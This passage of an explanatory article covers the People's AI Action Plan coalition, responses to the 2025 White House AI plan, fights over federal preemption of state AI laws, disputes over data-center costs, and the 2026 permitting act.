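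Industry and several think tanks agreed. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, said in Iyer's collection that beating China required building infrastructure, removing regulatory obstacles and promoting exports together. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, said that regulation had left Europe without a serious technology sector. Hedger was criticizing Biden, but his point also counts against the coalition's claim that stricter rules would produce more innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the plan "a wise policy course" but warned that a later administration could easily undo it unless Congress acted.

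The plan's supporters could also point to its measures for workers. The Treasury would clarify that employers can pay for many kinds of AI training tax-free. A new research hub at the Labor Department would track how AI affects jobs, and the department would use available money to retrain people who lost theirs. The plan would use apprenticeships to train the electricians and heating and cooling technicians needed for construction. Kratsios said the aim was to ensure that "American workers and families thrive in the AI era".

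On his podcast, Sacks also made a more general argument for moving fast: "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He compared stopping technology to ordering the tides to stop. AI Now had rejected this assumption of inevitability in its 2025 report.

### The case against it

Myers West told Hendrix that for nearly a decade, technology companies had brought up a race with China whenever Congress came close to regulating them, including when it considered a package of antitrust bills and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. That is a good reason to distrust the argument when a company makes it, but it does not show that the competition is imaginary. She also made an objection that bears more directly on the plan: a government that bets on a few dominant firms ends up building monopolies, and this has a poor record as industrial policy.

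The administration was trying to get schools, hospitals, the military and foreign countries to use more AI. Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition suggested that if investors needed the president to find customers for them, they might have put in too much money. The administration said large organizations were slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complicated regulations and a lack of clear standards. If distrust is a large part of the problem, weakening the FTC seems a poor way to solve it. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) warned that a broad reading of the instruction to review past FTC cases would put business interests ahead of consumer protection.

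Critics asked who would pay for data centers. J.B. Branch said in Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* that household electricity bills would rise to subsidize cheap power for the industry. The administration promised a "reliable and affordable power grid for all Americans" and proposed to study how large users could manage their demand when the grid is under strain. It did not propose that data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Omaar, who supported the plan, also thought energy bills mattered, because the public would need to see benefits such as lower bills before backing it.

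Gerety argued that states could get a better deal if they had the power to bargain. A state might agree to host a data center on condition that the company paid for grid upgrades and renewable energy. She feared that federal pressure would weaken states' bargaining position. In Virginia, she said, the Defense Department had intervened against state bills that would only have required transparency about energy use.

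The data-center order would reduce federal environmental review, but agencies can create exclusions only for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. The order also does not remove local zoning or state regulation of utilities. Some critics overstated its effects, including Lisa Gilbert, co-president of Public Citizen, who said it would allow new data centers "without requiring environmental review or local input".

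The offer to workers drew the most scorn. Myers West called it "a feint at economic populism", and Gerety said it was "very thin", with no mention of unions and a role for agencies that the administration had gutted. Gerety's criticism is largely accurate. The retraining would use existing funds and legal powers, and the bodies that design training programs would consist of employers, industry groups and unspecified "workforce stakeholders". The research on job losses could still help unions, which need the same figures when they bargain.

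The order on "woke AI" worried civil-liberties groups. Gerety called the policy "a censorship regime", and Samir Jain of CDT said the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the government may choose what to buy but may not use that power to punish a company for the views its products express to other customers. As written, the order does not do this, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to change its model for everyone.

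In a related instruction, the plan directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. This looks more like a political signal than a policy. Lima-Strong checked the 2023 guidance and found that it never mentions misinformation or climate change, although it discusses AI's environmental impact and recommends that a "diverse team" inform decisions.

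### Where the signatories differed

Some coalition members had only criticism for the plan. KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance said it "opens the floodgates" to technology and oil companies. The Economic Security Project said it offered Americans "nothing but higher costs and corporate consolidation". On 23 July Myers West said the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires" (AI Now Institute, *Trump Unveils AI Plan That Aims to Clamp Down on Regulations*). The coalition's launch release contains almost the same phrase, so reading the plan does not seem to have changed AI Now's view.

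Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* called the plan "action without vision or direction" and a handout to powerful companies. But Nicholas Garcia, the group's senior policy counsel, described the work on evaluations, interpretability, open models and national security risks as "critically important", and thought it showed that some experts' comments had reached the White House. Jain also welcomed the support for evaluations and open models and the attention to security, but judged the plan "highly unbalanced" overall.

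Copyright divided the members more sharply. In his speech, Trump had defended a right to read and learn. Garcia said Trump was "absolutely correct" and that the right should extend to training AI. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's other co-president, wanted rules to ensure that "people's work is not appropriated by Big Tech". Both groups had signed the People's AI Action Plan, which does not mention copyright.

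People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk were warmer toward the plan than most of the coalition. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer, reported that almost everyone its writer had spoken to that week was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", though he objected to its treatment of state laws. These observers had expected an administration hostile to regulation to ignore the dangers of advanced AI, but found several pages on them. Most of the coalition's members had other priorities, which the plan did much less to address.

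### How the press covered the statement

The progressive press covered the coalition most fully. Common Dreams ran a separate story on the launch that quoted the organizers and listed members whose work the website featured. *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025), an item from the regulatory news service MLex, consisted of a short summary and the official statement.

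In the general press, the statement usually appeared as a brief passage in a story about the White House plan. O'Brien and Swenson covered it in the last three paragraphs of their Associated Press report, which many outlets could reprint. Kerr gave it two paragraphs in the Guardian, between figures on industry lobbying and a list of companies that had praised the White House plan, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. The technology site Ars Technica described the statement as a "competing" plan, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reposted. Another story, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI Plan*, named three of the signatories but didn't mention any of their proposals.

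Journalists used the coalition mainly as evidence that the White House plan had opponents. The timing made that likely, because launching a day early gave reporters writing about Trump's plan a ready critical response but also tied the coalition's news to a much bigger story. The coalition's statement was three paragraphs long and gave reporters little else to explain. ConsumerAffairs attributed a demand for transparency to the statement, but this may have come from the linked proposals, several of which would require companies to disclose how their systems work.

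There is little sign that those the coalition criticized felt any need to respond. O'Brien and Swenson quoted no reply from the administration or a company, and neither the supporters nor the critics in Iyer's collection mentioned the statement, although several of the critics had signed it. EPIC referred to the People's AI Action Plan in its response on 23 July, but Public Citizen and Public Knowledge did not. Outside criticism is equally hard to find, perhaps because the statement made so few commitments that opponents had little to attack. The arguments that followed were about the White House plan. A week later, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) criticized that plan in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, but more carefully than Public Citizen had at first. Branch had described states as "held hostage", whereas the later article said that provisions "may undermine"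 their laws.

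## State AI laws and data centers, August 2025 to December 2026

The coalition does not appear to have acted under its own name after July 2025. The AI Now Institute's list of its activities, which runs to June 2026, mentions the People's AI Action Plan only at its launch. There is no known later letter, bill or testimony from the whole coalition. Members kept working on state AI laws and data centers alone or in other alliances, often with groups that had never signed the statement.

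### The second attempt at preemption

Sarah Myers West had warned that the state-law moratorium could return by the fall. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were again considering preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so a member who dislikes one provision has little hope of stopping the whole bill.

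Two days later Demand Progress (2025) released a joint letter against the idea. The signers cited the Senate's 99–1 vote and a poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI and data security. They also argued that holding companies responsible for harm had helped earlier technologies, including the car, because people adopt what they trust. The car is an awkward example for opponents of preemption because federal law has set most US vehicle safety standards since the 1960s and bars states from setting different ones.

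Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. Trump then turned to an executive order.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It went well beyond the state-funding clause in the White House plan:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that made AI models alter truthful outputs.
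- States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, namely what remained after they had paid for building networks. Agencies would also consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
- David Sacks and Michael Kratsios would draft a preemption bill for Congress. They were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI. State rules on data centers were also exempt, apart from general permitting reforms.

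The order does not void any state laws, so the task force has to persuade judges to block them. It could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument when it upheld California's rules on pork. States can argue that the administration has no power to add new conditions to the broadband funding, because Congress created that program in 2021 and set its terms.

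The federal government has a better chance in court against state laws that require companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content. Even a weak case may deter a state legislature that can't afford years of litigation.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption also organized. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, published a letter from organizations that wanted Congress to temporarily override state AI laws. The organizations argued that this would help startups compete and attract investment, and that existing laws and federal agencies would still protect the public while Congress wrote a national framework. Staff losses at the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau weaken the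 argument about public protection.

In March the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and ban state regulation of AI, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause new AI data centers nationwide*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and would apply to state regulation of how companies develop AI models, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have been longer and much broader.

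Obernolte and Trahan gave their reasons in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", they wrote, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50. That is a good argument for a federal standard, because a developer can't easily train a different model for each state, but a weaker one for stopping states from going further, since Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it.

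Several signatories of the People's AI Action Plan opposed the draft through an alliance older than the plan's coalition. On 21 May, while Trahan was still negotiating, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a letter urging her to reject any deal. The letter's signers said they had spent the past year fighting preemption, so their work began in the spring of 2025, before the plan was published.

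The advertising watchdog Check My Ads published another letter from about 130 groups to Senate Majority Leader John Thune. The signers included three coalition members: Data & Society, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Consumer Federation of America. The Communications Workers of America and groups for artists and crime survivors also signed.

Civil-rights groups objected to what the draft left out. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that faulty systems would keep people from getting jobs, housing and health care. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, more than 200 state lawmakers from both parties and 42 states also asked Congress to reject preemption.

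AI Now continued to work in Congress under its own name. That June, Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and her colleague Katie Wells before a House subcommittee on worker protection.

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a bill would be a harder choice for signatories than the 2025 moratorium, which they could oppose without giving anything up because its supporters had offered no federal rules in exchange. No preemption bill is known to have become law by early December 2026.

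### What data centers cost and what they bring

The AI Now Institute treats AI laws and limits on data centers as one cause. *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argued that communities need both, so that any data center they accept cannot run technology that harms people. Most local opponents of data centers have more immediate concerns, starting with their electricity bills.

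Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected the share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Utilities must build power lines and plants to meet that demand, and they usually spread much of the cost across all their customers. If a planned data center never opens, those customers may still have to pay for the lines and plants built to serve it.

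Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, is the best-studied example. The legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs at the time. But it estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

In March 2026 Trump made a "ratepayer protection" agreement with Google, Microsoft and other companies to shield consumers from such costs, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont objected that voters needed more than companies' voluntary assurances.

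The evidence on water is more mixed. The environmental law group Earthjustice wrote in *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* that 40 percent of data centers are in areas of high water stress. The Virginia researchers found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building. Both can be true, because water use depends heavily on the cooling system, and a modest amount matters more in a dry place.

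The strongest case for data centers is economic. In some Virginia localities they provided as much as 31 percent of local revenue, which pays for schools and keeps other taxes down. Construction can employ about 1,500 people on one site at its peak, which explains the building trades' support, but a typical finished center employs only about 50. Virginia also gave up more than $900 million in the 2023 fiscal year through its tax exemption for the industry, so a project can benefit its county while costing the state money.

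### Memphis

Memphis, where the signatory Memphis Community Against Pollution is based, has had several of these disputes at once. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned a former appliance factory in the southwest of the city into a data center. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

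xAI ran the turbines without air permits. The county health department said that temporary units did not need one for their first 364 days. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted as many as 35 turbines from the air. That July the department issued a permit for 15.

The evidence on local air quality is incomplete. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the law center pointed out that they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Residents near the site also had reason to distrust reassurances, since they had lived with industrial pollution for decades.

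City leaders wanted the tax revenue, and the council reserved a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles. The coalition's organizers had demanded that residents have a say over whether to host the project, but residents received only a share of the benefit. For its second Memphis data center, xAI placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Memphis officials have no authority.

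### From conditions to moratoriums

Signatories have proposed both conditions and outright limits on data centers. Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition argued in 2025 that states should bargain for grid upgrades and renewable energy. AI Now went further on 8 December 2025, when it launched a report on using policy to stop data-center expansion, together with a panel of organizers.

The AI Now Institute's online data center toolkit starts with local government. Councils can change their zoning codes to control where and how companies build, and can set strict noise limits. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes binding renewable-energy requirements and an analysis of what each project would cost local electricity customers. AI Now also wants the federal government to rule out a bailout of the industry. It sees existing government support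 as a step toward one, including a $1 billion federal loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft.

The racial-justice group MediaJustice published *The People Say No*, a report on resistance to data centers in the South, along with a curriculum for organizers. People can oppose data centers without rejecting AI altogether. The technology cooperative May First described an informal poll at a webinar where MediaJustice presented this work. In the poll, 27 participants chose the end of the scale that favored re-imagining AI for radical purposes, and six chose the end that favored abolishing it.

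Local opposition helped block or stall 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *AI First* (Climate and Community Institute, 2026). The stalled projects may still go ahead, and opposition was not always the only cause. Starting in August 2025, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere passed data center moratoriums, and at least 11 states were considering similar measures by March 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). New York legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to halt permits for new data centers for at least three years.

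In December 2025, more than 200 advocacy groups called for a national pause on new AI data centers, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch rather than the coalition. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill to impose one in March 2026. The pause would last until Congress passed protections, including a guarantee that new data centers would not raise consumers' bills. The bill would also stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

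By October 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). In the elections of 3 November, voters and local governments around the country passed dozens of moratoriums, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning on AI and tech company accountability. These counts come from Brown, an opponent of the industry, in *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* (2026).

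Many winning Democrats had promised to make data centers pay for their power, as Heatmap News noted. A candidate can promise that without wanting to stop construction, so the results support a narrower conclusion than AI Now's claim that voters had rejected "the AI buildout". Congress soon had to vote on a bill that combined such payments with faster construction.

### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

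Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in September 2026. It runs to nearly 500 pages and covers pipelines, solar farms, transmission lines, nuclear plants and much else. According to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026), it speeds up permits, narrows environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to revoke permits. Data centers stand to gain, though they are not the bill's main subject, because power shortages are their biggest obstacle.

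In return, the Act directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States can use the money to lower other customers' rates. The Act also creates a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers. The consultants Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards reported that the estimate covers a decade.

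The AI Now Institute was one of many groups that opposed the bill. On 13 November it published the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) on its own behalf, not the coalition's. AI Now called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objected that the bill would indirectly subsidize the industry and take away the few means that local, state and Tribal authorities had of holding technology companies accountable, while offering only "token ratepayer protections" in exchange.

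If the consultants are right, "token" is too strong, but the sum is modest. Spread over ten years and all US households, $35 billion is roughly $25 per household a year, and some of it would go to businesses. The estimate covers only transmission, and some further protections depend on states choosing to adopt them.

Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who wanted permitting reform, supported the objection about local and Tribal power. She voted against the bill because it changed historic-preservation law in ways that Tribes across the country opposed.

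Both sides exaggerated. Some supporters claimed that the bill would not help data centers at all, which Heatmap News judged untrue. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to tie it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript of a call among environmental groups. The renewable-energy industry backed the bill because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines, and business and labor groups praised it as a way to get the country building again. Most environmental groups opposed it, partly because the Trump administration would control the permits for two more years.

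The Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) quotes him promising to build "the biggest projects anywhere in the world". AI Now had opposed the bill, which became law a month after elections that the group saw as a victory.

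### The People's AI Assembly and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Two later efforts resemble the coalition. One was the People's AI Assembly, which the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization that covers labor, held in New York City on 19 October 2026. Their invitation, *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, lists no other hosts, and More Perfect Union's events arm paid for it. The name echoes the People's AI Action Plan, and AI Now helped organize both, but there is no sign that the plan's signatories convened the assembly or that it represented them.

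*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 brought some signatories into a very different alliance. It grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans, for which the Future of Life Institute wrote a preamble, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. This connects the coalition's concerns about harms such as lost work and concentrated power to the fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that people will lose control of it.

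The AFT, the campaign group Ekō, the Economic Security Project and Public Citizen endorsed both the People's AI Action Plan and the declaration. Their new allies on the declaration included Pause AI and ControlAI, which focus on the danger of superintelligence, and conservative and religious groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. This alliance crossed party lines, whereas the plan's coalition had drawn mainly from the left.

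Ekō, one of the signatories, presented the declaration in its own terms. In its appeal for signatures, *Pro Human Declaration*, Ekō attacks billionaires who want to keep AI unregulated and complains of surveillance, addicted children and propaganda. The appeal lists the declaration's five themes, including human control and the accountability of AI companies, but does not mention superintelligence.
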